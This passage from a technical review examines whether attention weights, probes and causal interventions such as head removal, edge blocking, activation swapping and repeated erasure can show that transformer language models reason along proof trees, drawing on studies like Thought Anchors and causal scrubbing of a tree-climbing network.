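Abnar and Zuidema's main model had no causal mask, and they warn that rollout would favour early tokens in models that have one. Hou and colleagues prove an extreme form of this and give it as a reason for not building MechanisticProbe on accumulated attention. Under the mask, the first position can attend only to itself, so it always consists entirely of the first token. Suppose every other position gives at least $\varepsilon$ of its weight to the first position in every layer. The share that comes from all other tokens then shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\varepsilon$ per layer, and after $L$ layers the first token's share $s$ satisfies

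$$s \;\geq\; 1-(1-\varepsilon)^L$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 and 32 layers, this is at least 0.97. In the accumulated table, nearly all of the final vector would appear to come from the first token, even for a model that uses the tenth statement to answer correctly.

The proof covers only one head per layer and leaves out the residual stream, the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Adding the residual term from rollout halves $\varepsilon$ and lowers the bound from 0.97 to 0.81. Hou and colleagues also assume that every visible weight is at least $\varepsilon$. Since the weights add up to 1, $\varepsilon$ can't exceed 1 divided by the number of tokens, so a value of 0.1 allows at most ten tokens. For 100 tokens, $\varepsilon$ can be at most 0.01, which lowers the bound for 32 layers to 0.28.

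Because of attention sinks, the first token can realistically take over in long texts too. If every later position gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token in each of 32 layers, rollout assigns that token more than 99.99% of the final vector, even with the residual term. If the token's value vectors are short, hardly any of that share reflects content that came from the token. So rollout corrects the labelling of positions but worsens the error from ignoring vector lengths, which compounds from layer to layer.

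### Nested brackets without informative attention

A network can process a nested structure with attention weights that show no trace of it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". Which closing bracket may come next depends on the most recent bracket still open. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, and earlier researchers had seen attention heads that seemed to do the same by attending to the last open bracket.

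Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate such bracket strings, at any length, with uniform attention, meaning that each position gives equal weight to itself and every earlier position. The proof assumes a causal mask, a special start token and a limit on how deeply the brackets nest. The transformer needs no information about position, but the construction uses a feed-forward network with six layers, where ordinary transformers have two.

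It works because matching brackets cancel. The first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends on its type and depth. The second layer turns these vectors into contributions that are exact opposites for an opening bracket and its partner. For the string "[()", the two round brackets add up to zero and only the square bracket remains, so the feed-forward network can determine that the next closing bracket must be "]". If several brackets are still open, the depth of the last one identifies it. The start token distinguishes a string from the same string written twice, which would otherwise have the same average.

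In such a network, even a perfect attention tree probe would find nothing, because the weights are the same for every string of a given length. All the relevant information is in the value vectors. Wen and colleagues confirmed that models with attention fixed as uniform can learn the task with more than 99% accuracy.

Training usually produces non-uniform attention, but it doesn't reliably produce the stack pattern. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head from many random starting points. Every model predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time, yet most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the models had position information, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Fixing the first layer in advance reduced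 the difference to 0.24, so strong constraints can make the patterns more similar.

They also report patterns that look structured but don't accurately represent the bracket structure. These would lead to false agreement, whereas uniform attention leads to false disagreement.

The proof doesn't show how common any of this is in large language models. The trained networks fell well short on strings about 16 times as long as those in training, so they had not learned the general rule. Some of the variety may come from networks learning different imperfect solutions.

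### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about similar questions before anyone looked for reasoning trees. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The networks they tested had a single attention layer on top. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when the word is left out. These two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly or moderately with the attention weights.

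They then kept the trained network fixed and changed only its attention weights. They first shuffled the weights, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged, and found some. They argued that the original weights can't be presented as the reason for a prediction if quite different weights lead to the same one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected, among other things, that Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text, which shows that alternatives exist for each prediction but not that any model would produce them consistently. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. This was fairly easy, but the alternative weights did worse in a diagnostic test, in which a simpler network that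 sees each word separately has to make the prediction using those weights. The original weights therefore contained information about the task that the alternatives lacked.

Both results can be right, because they test different claims. Jain and Wallace's search shows that a prediction need not depend on one particular set of weights, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic shows that the weights a model learns can still be informative. A tree probe relies on the weights being informative when it reads heights from them. The conclusion that the model reasons along the tree needs something closer to evidence that its predictions depend on those weights.

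The kind of task matters too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the training of adversarial models and found that it produced different attention for text classification but not for question answering and logical inference. In those two tasks a model often has to find a particular passage, so fewer alternative attention patterns may work. This somewhat supports treating attention as evidence about reasoning, although the networks were again recurrent. Other experiments, which Brunner and colleagues review, are less encouraging. Serrano and Smith found that removing words in the order of their gradients changed a network's decision sooner than removing them in the order of their attention weights. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to display misleading attention with very little loss of accuracy.

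### Measures that follow contributions more closely

Vector length corrects for short value vectors, but a long contribution can still have no effect if later layers ignore its direction. A gradient takes direction into account. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on a token, and $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the head's output at position $i$, then

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\; g_i \cdot f(x_j)$$

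The product is large only if the weight is large, the vector is long, and the vector points in a direction that matters for the prediction. This is one form of gradient saliency, which measures only the effect of small changes. When either of two facts would be enough for the answer, a small change to one may hardly affect the loss, so both can score low even though the model uses them.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a more direct measure, Value Zeroing. It sets one token's value vector to zero in one layer, leaves the queries, keys and weights unchanged, and measures how much the vectors at other positions change. The measurement comes after the feed-forward network, so it includes that network's effect, which weights and vector lengths both miss. Researchers can also join such contributions into a graph and trace back from the output, keeping only the strongest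 links at each step, to find the information flow routes for one prediction. The resulting graph resembles a reasoning tree more closely than a table of weights does, but its nodes are still positions at particular layers, and a researcher has to decide which of them represent steps of the argument.

In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply gradient saliency to models that write out their reasoning. For each pair of tokens, they multiply the attention weight by its gradient and take the absolute value. They average the results over heads, then over all pairs of tokens between two reasoning steps. This gives a map for each layer that shows how strongly each step draws on earlier ones.

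They compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems. In incorrect ones, the early layers drew mostly on the step in progress and its neighbours and much less on the question. In the later layers, the influence of the reasoning on the final summary faded with depth in all solutions, but faster in the incorrect ones. Solution length could contribute to these differences. The saliency at each position adds up to 1, so each earlier step would tend to receive less if the incorrect solutions were longer. Comparing solutions of equal length would settle this.

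Xu and colleagues also tried to repair the flow of information. In the early layers, their method raises attention to the question or the earlier reasoning whenever it falls below a set minimum. In the late layers, it adds a small amount of the previous step's average value vector at the start of the next step. Accuracy rose for five models on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, without retraining. The improvement suggests that access to earlier steps matters, but it doesn't confirm any particular link in the maps, since the method acts on whole stretches of text at once.

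### How well does attention agree with interventions?

*Thought Anchors* puts numbers on the agreement between attention and the effects of changing the reasoning. The researchers took 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had written to 10 mathematics problems, with an average of 144 sentences each. They measured the importance of sentences in three ways:

- **Attention:** the average weight that a sentence receives from later ones, in the heads that concentrate most on a few sentences.
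- **Resampling:** the model writes the rest of the solution 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from the point just before it. The researchers then compare how often a given later sentence, or one with nearly the same meaning, still appears.
- **Suppression:** the researchers block all attention to the sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how much the predictions in each later sentence change.

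The table shows the average rank correlations, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and resampling | Sentence | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.30) |
| Attention and suppression | Sentence | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) |
| Suppression and resampling | Pair of sentences | 0.20 (0.12 to 0.27) |
| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | Pair of sentences | 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40) |

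Attention and resampling scores were positively correlated in 18 of the 20 solutions, so the agreement is unlikely to be an accident, but it is weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 means that the two methods rank a pair of sentences in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The two interventions also agree only weakly with each other, so the low figures aren't all evidence against attention. Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including effects that pass through other sentences, while suppression is meant to measure only the direct effect. That may be why the two agree better at short distances. Resampling is also noisy, and suppression puts the model into a state that didn't occur in training.

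Sentence position could account for some of the agreement or hide some of it. A later sentence shares attention with more preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but the sentences that follow it are closer on average, which raises its score. The researchers left out the nearest sentences and found no sign that position invalidated their results, but they did not fully correct for it. A correlation calculated among sentences at similar positions would be more informative.

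Removing these heads gave somewhat stronger evidence that they matter. The intact model solved 64% of a set of problems. Its accuracy fell to 28% when the researchers removed the 512 heads that concentrate most on particular sentences, and to 37% when they removed equal numbers of other heads from the same layers. When they removed only 256 heads, the difference was small (49% against 53%).

None of these figures directly tests a tree, because the attention score measures how much attention a sentence receives from all later sentences together, while a tree shows which later sentence uses which earlier one. In one solution, the model first calculated that a number has 20 binary digits and later arrived at the correct answer, 19. Suppression linked the model's early doubt about the first answer (sentence 12) to the new result (sentence 43) and to the explanation of the discrepancy (sentence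 66). The attention scores picked out many of the same sentences, but the links between them came from suppression. Testing the links in an attention tree would require comparing each sentence pair's attention weight with its suppression effect, among pairs that are equally far apart.

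## What would show that the model uses the tree?

A probe can find a tree in the attention weights even if the model never uses it. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this. For further evidence, they removed attention heads from GPT-2 and compared LLaMA's accuracy with its height score.

### Removing heads from GPT-2

For the number task, Hou and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how much their attention depends on the size of the numbers. For each head, they averaged the weights that the last position gives to the smallest number, the second smallest and so on, and computed the entropy

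$$H = -\sum_{r=1}^{16} p_r \log_2 p_r$$

where $p_r$ is the average share that goes to the number of rank $r$. A head that ignores size has an entropy of 4 bits, and a head that always picks the same rank has an entropy of 0. They calculated the same measure for position in the list, then removed heads in order, starting with the lowest entropy.

Removing the 10% of heads most sensitive to size (about 14 heads) lowered accuracy sharply. Removing the 40% most sensitive to position (about 58 heads) barely changed it, and for k = 1 accuracy stayed high even with 90% removed.

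This supports the claim that GPT-2 needs heads that respond to size, which a probe alone could not show. But the reference tree implies more specifically that the model first collects the k smallest numbers and then picks the largest of them. A model could instead count how many numbers are smaller than each one and return the number with a count of k − 1. Or it could find the smallest number, then the next smallest, and so on for k steps. All three procedures need heads that respond to size, so removing those heads would make any of them fail.

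The comparison with position heads doesn't help distinguish the procedures either. The numbers come in random order, so no correct procedure depends on where they stand in the list. A better comparison would be with heads that respond to size but have no role in the tree, such as heads that single out the largest number when k is 3.

The order of removal also matters, because the heads with the lowest size entropy are removed first. A head that attends only to the answer has a size entropy of 0, while a head that attends equally to the eight smallest numbers has an entropy of 3 bits, so heads that pick out the answer are removed early. Some head has to bring the answer to the last position no matter how the model finds it, so an early drop in accuracy may reflect only the loss of this final step.

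The model's errors would be more informative. If the model follows the tree, removing only the heads that choose among the k smallest numbers should produce wrong answers that still come from those k numbers. Removing the heads that collect those k numbers should produce some wrong answers that are larger numbers. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a model that counts.

### Accuracy and the height score

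For LLaMA, the evidence is that accuracy correlated with the height score (0.71) across samples of ProofWriter questions. Its correlation with the selection score was only 0.27.

Input length probably doesn't explain the 0.71, but other kinds of difficulty could still lower both accuracy and the height score. Some ProofWriter rules begin with "if", while others have a form like "Nice people are smart". If one form is harder for LLaMA, it will get more of those questions wrong. Its attention to such rules might also look unusual, so the probe would misclassify more of them as facts. Accuracy and the height score would then fall together even if the model didn't use the heights.

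Such a difficulty would have to be severe to produce the reported correlation, though. If we treat the height score as the share of questions that the probe gets right, averages over random samples correlate about as strongly as results on individual questions. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, the model and the probe each fail on 82% of these and on 1% of the others, and their failures are otherwise unrelated. The correlation is then 0.71. If they each failed on 40% of the hard questions, it would be only 0.29. The reported correlation therefore suggests a close connection between the height pattern and whatever decides the answer, but it doesn't show which causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

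Hou and colleagues also negated one useless statement in each question. Accuracy fell by about 10% in samples with a height score below 0.7 and rose by about 4% in samples with a high score. They interpret this as greater robustness to noise. The result is still a correlation, since the edit does not change the tree itself.

### Testing one edge at a time

A stricter test is to intervene on one edge of the tree and check which conclusions change. Suppose the text contains A (Erin is cold), B (cold people are rough) and C (rough people are white), plus an unrelated fact (Dave is big) and a rule that big people are kind. If the model uses the annotated tree, intervening on each edge should make a different set of conclusions fail.

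| Question | Without the edge from A to B | Without the edge from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Is Erin cold? | Still correct | Still correct |
| Is Erin rough? | Fails | Still correct |
| Is Erin white? | Fails | Fails |
| Is Dave kind? | Still correct | Still correct |

To block the edge from A to B, one sets the mask term to minus infinity wherever a token of B would attend to a token of A. One then asks all the questions again and computes

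$$E = \bar\Delta_{\text{dependent}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{other}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop in the model's preference for the right answer, averaged over the questions that depend on the edge and over those that do not. The same calculation for edges outside the tree, with similar attention weights and distances, shows how large $E$ becomes when one blocks any strong connection. Only a clearly larger value for the tree's own edges would support the tree.

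It is hard to know which attention links to block. The model may combine A and B at the position of the question, in which case blocking attention between the two statements has no effect even if the model follows the tree. Blocking all attention to A removes a fact that every sound procedure needs, so it can't show whether the model uses the tree.

We can also swap an internal state between two texts. Swapping the intermediate conclusion "Erin is rough", which appears nowhere in the text, is more informative than replacing A at the input with "Erin is big". Replacing A amounts to editing the text, so any model that answers correctly would change its answers. Once we have found the layer and position where the model stores "Erin is rough", we can replace the vector there with the one from the same place in a text that implies Erin is round. If the original text also has a rule that round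 people are tall, the model should now answer that Erin is tall, and no longer that she is white. General damage to the network could destroy a correct answer but is unlikely to produce this new one. Inserting a vector from a text where Erin is rough for a different reason should leave the answers unchanged.

### A transformer that climbs a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* ran tests of this kind on a network small enough to examine completely. The network has six layers with one head each and 1.2 million parameters. Its input is a shuffled list of the edges of a 16-node binary tree, followed by a goal and the root, and it must output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

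The researchers concluded that the network works backward from the goal:

1. In the first layer, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end. A linear probe could then recover the whole edge from that position with an F1 of 1.00, up from 0.11 before the layer.
2. In each later layer, the head looks for the edge that ends at the current node and copies the node where that edge starts. The researchers call this a deduction head.
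3. After six layers, the network has climbed up to five edges.

They tested the deduction heads by swapping outputs between trees. If the head in layer 3 finds the node two edges above the goal, its output should depend on that node and on nothing else in the tree. They therefore replaced its output with the output from a different tree that has the same node in that place, and did the same for the other layers. This method, causal scrubbing, measures how much of the network's performance survives:

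$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

$L_{\text{model}}$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ the loss after the swap, and $L_{\text{random}}$ the loss from guessing evenly. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100%.

A head that had no effect on the output would also pass this test. This is a minor concern here because the network has just six heads and no other way to move information between positions. LLaMA has 1,024 heads, so one would also have to show that the heads in question affect its output.

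Five steps are not enough for longer paths. In one example, the goal lies nine edges below the root, so climbing from the goal stops four edges short. The network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at what the researchers call register tokens, which are commas and other positions no longer needed for anything else. In the last layers, it joins the partial paths to the one from the goal.

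The attention weights were so concentrated that the researchers could read off which partial path each register token should contain, and a linear probe found these paths in the residual stream with an F1 of 92.8%. The researchers then replaced the vectors at the register tokens with vectors from other trees. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a clear effect beyond that, whereas general damage would have affected the short paths too.

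Even so, the partial paths did not fully determine the predictions. The network also has a fallback that favours children of the current node that have children themselves. The heads in the last two layers attend to the end of every edge except those that start at the current node. Each edge they attend to lowers the score of the node where it ends and raises the score of the node where it starts. Leaves therefore end up with lower scores, and most other nodes stay about level. The current node's children that have children gain because nothing lowers their scores.

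A tree probe would decode this fallback incorrectly. The edges to the favoured nodes receive little attention, so a decoder that selects the strongest weights would leave them out.

When the researchers repeated the swaps but left intact the information that the last two heads take from the register tokens and the ends of edges, the model recovered most of its performance on paths of all lengths. The three mechanisms seem to explain most of what the network does. The analysis covers only edge lists that run from the leaves to the root, although preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

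### The same pattern without the mechanism

Without tests like these, a convincing pattern can mislead. Coconut reasons in vectors, called "thoughts", instead of words. Its first thoughts give some probability to several candidate nodes in a graph, and later ones shift it toward nodes that lead to the target. Aswal and colleagues found this apparent graph search in a control model without Coconut's feedback loop.

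The control model was trained on the same sequence of exercises but had fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts. When Aswal and colleagues kept the loop and changed the sequence of exercises, the pattern reversed, and the probability was highest near the start of the graph. The loop was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the apparent search.

They also compared each model's accuracy on two tasks with and without its thoughts. CODI, the model in the last row, learns to compress written reasoning into vectors.

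| Model | Graph task | Graph task, no thoughts | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, no thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, changed exercises | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| Control without the loop | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

A clear search pattern is weak evidence that a model depends on it. Coconut's thoughts showed such a pattern on the graph task, though the model hardly relied on them there. It relied on them heavily for arithmetic, but they rarely held several candidates at once.

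Coconut's thoughts could still affect its answers on the graph task, even though it managed without them. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in the thought vectors to which the model's loss was most sensitive and amplified them. Strongly amplifying these directions changed many more answers than amplifying random ones did.

### Removing directions is not enough

Dawes and colleagues tested whether models use the tree structure that their probes found in the residual stream. In one layer of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, they erased six dimensions, five for the distance between nodes and one for depth, and had the model redo problems it had solved correctly. They compared this with erasing six random dimensions and with erasing the six in which the vectors for the model's written reasoning vary most. On small binary trees, erasing the tree dimensions reduced accuracy about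 as much as erasing the six with the most variation. The tree dimensions therefore matter to the model's performance, but the loss of accuracy alone does not show that they matter because they encode the tree.

The results for school mathematics are less clear. The reasoning model lost 20 of its 364 correct answers (5.49%) when the distance dimensions were erased, compared with 10 (2.75%) for random dimensions. It lost only 16 when the depth dimension was erased as well, so some of the difference may be noise. An older chat model lost far more, 33.77% compared with 6.23% for random dimensions.

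On a third task, finding the common ancestor of two nodes, the erasure changed which problems the reasoning model solved but not how many. Before the erasure, the model solved 33 of 82 problems. Afterwards, it solved 17 of those and 16 that it had previously got wrong. When random dimensions were erased instead, it solved 24 of the original 33 and 11 that it had previously got wrong.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) objects to this whole kind of test on the grounds that erasing the direction a probe uses doesn't erase the information. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, as the vector $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first number. Erasing that number leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second number. The effect on the model's accuracy doesn't show whether the model needs $y$. Accuracy collapses if the model uses the first number, even though the information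 is still there, and doesn't change if the model uses the second, even though it depends on the information completely.

Jiang found that in small networks that track brackets or running totals, new probes regained almost exactly their original accuracy after the erasure (1.000 before and after in one case, 0.987 and 0.988 in another). Jiang then repeatedly fitted a new probe and erased its direction until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone.

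Repeated erasure reversed the conclusion. On two of the three tasks, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance when one direction was erased, which made the information look irrelevant. After repeated erasure, they lost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, compared with at most 3.9% after random erasures of the same size, so they did need the information. In one training run of one network, however, new probes fell to chance after 23 erasures but the network still solved the task, so it didn't need the linearly readable information in that layer.

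The comparison with random erasures matters because erasing many dimensions is harmful in itself. On the bracket task, a small transformer lost 59% of its accuracy above chance when 100 random dimensions were erased. The difference was much clearer with 32 dimensions, where the model lost 83% when the probe's directions were erased and 4% when random ones were. Information stored nonlinearly could also survive all of these erasures.

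Dawes and colleagues' probes improved considerably when they could use 50 components of the vectors instead of 10, so information about the tree probably survived the removal of six dimensions. It might also survive the removal of attention heads. Hou and colleagues conclude that changing the probing scores would change GPT-2's accuracy, but they infer the change in the scores from how they chose the heads. Retraining the probe on the remaining heads would measure that change directly. If the probe still found the tree after accuracy had collapsed, losing the tree couldn't explain the collapse.

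### When the model works around the test

A model may also respond to an intervention by changing how it reaches the answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers in writing. One solution begins 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. If the model calculates the second sum from the first, changing 511 to 611 in the second sum should make it write 641.

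For this step, the model gave the altered result only 21.1% of the time. When Kang and colleagues forced it to use attention weights from runs without an error, the figure rose to 73.3%. With weights from other runs that contained an error, it was 14.7%, so freezing the weights doesn't by itself explain the increase. The model apparently detects that something is wrong and shifts its attention away from the altered number. The 21.1% alone would suggest that the step usually doesn't matter, although it may matter a great deal when nobody interferes.

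If an edge of a reasoning tree is blocked, the model could still reach the conclusion by another route. It would therefore help to run the test twice, once with all other attention weights free to change and once with them frozen at their original values. If the model fails to reach the conclusion only when the other weights are frozen, it probably uses the edge but can find another route.

Some models have two routes to the same answer from the start. LLaMA might combine "Erin is cold" with the matching rule at the rule's position and again at the question. Blocking either route alone would then leave the answer intact, and only blocking both would show that the model needs the connection. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as a major reason causal tests mislead. Testing pairs of edges helps, but with 20 candidate edges there are 190 pairs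 to test.

The opposite error is to assume that the model normally uses a connection because changing it affects the output. The effect may show only that the model can use it. Kang and colleagues point to earlier work in which changing a normally unimportant part of a network activated a dormant pathway and altered the output.

### Several explanations can pass

Even a perfect result may not identify a single procedure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. One of these functions was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Ways to compute it include checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for each of the two input combinations that make it true.

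Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for how a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes XOR. They changed intermediate values in the network and checked whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several different places in the network. Many different parts of the network could also compute XOR on their own, and each part could be interpreted in several ways. The tests could not distinguish between these explanations, even though they contradict each other about what the network does inside.

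We don't know how often this happens in large models, where nobody can check every candidate. But because it can happen, a successful test of the reference tree is weaker evidence if nobody has tested its rivals. In the Erin example, the main rival is the equally valid order in which the model merges the two rules first. A second text, in which cold people are round and round people are white, can distinguish the two orders. The merged rule, that cold people are white, is the same in both texts, so swapping the state that stores it should have no effect. The intermediate conclusion is "Erin is rough" in one text and "Erin is round" in the other. If the model stores that conclusion, swapping it into the other text should stop the model from concluding that Erin is white, because no rule in that text applies to it.

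Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. For some purposes, it is enough that an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. Either order, for example, correctly predicts that Erin will no longer be white if one deletes the fact that Erin is cold. But the claim that a model reasons along a particular tree is about its intermediate steps, so it needs tests for which the rival trees predict different results.

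The table lists the main explanations for a high tree score and what each predicts. "Controls" means the untrained network, the positional baseline and the shuffled labels.

| Explanation | Score compared with controls | Correlation with accuracy | Removing the heads behind the score | Blocking one edge of the tree | Swapping an intermediate conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decoder, the mask or the order of the text produces the tree | About the same as at least one control | Only through shared difficulty | No more harm than removing similar heads | No more effect than similar edges | Dependent answers do not follow |
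| The heads respond to wording, and the model uses a shortcut | Higher, unless a control includes wording | Possible | Harm if the shortcut needs these heads | Any effect does not match the tree | Dependent answers do not follow |
| The weights contain the tree, but the model does not use it | Higher | Possible | Little harm | No more effect than similar edges | Dependent answers do not follow |
| The model follows another valid tree | Higher | Likely | Accuracy falls | Failures match the other tree | Works only for conclusions in the other tree |
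| The model follows the reference tree | Higher | Likely | Accuracy falls | Only dependent conclusions fail | Dependent answers change as predicted |
| The model follows the reference tree but has a backup route | Higher | Likely | Little harm until the backup goes too | Little effect unless one freezes attention or blocks both routes | Partial change, or none if the backup takes over |
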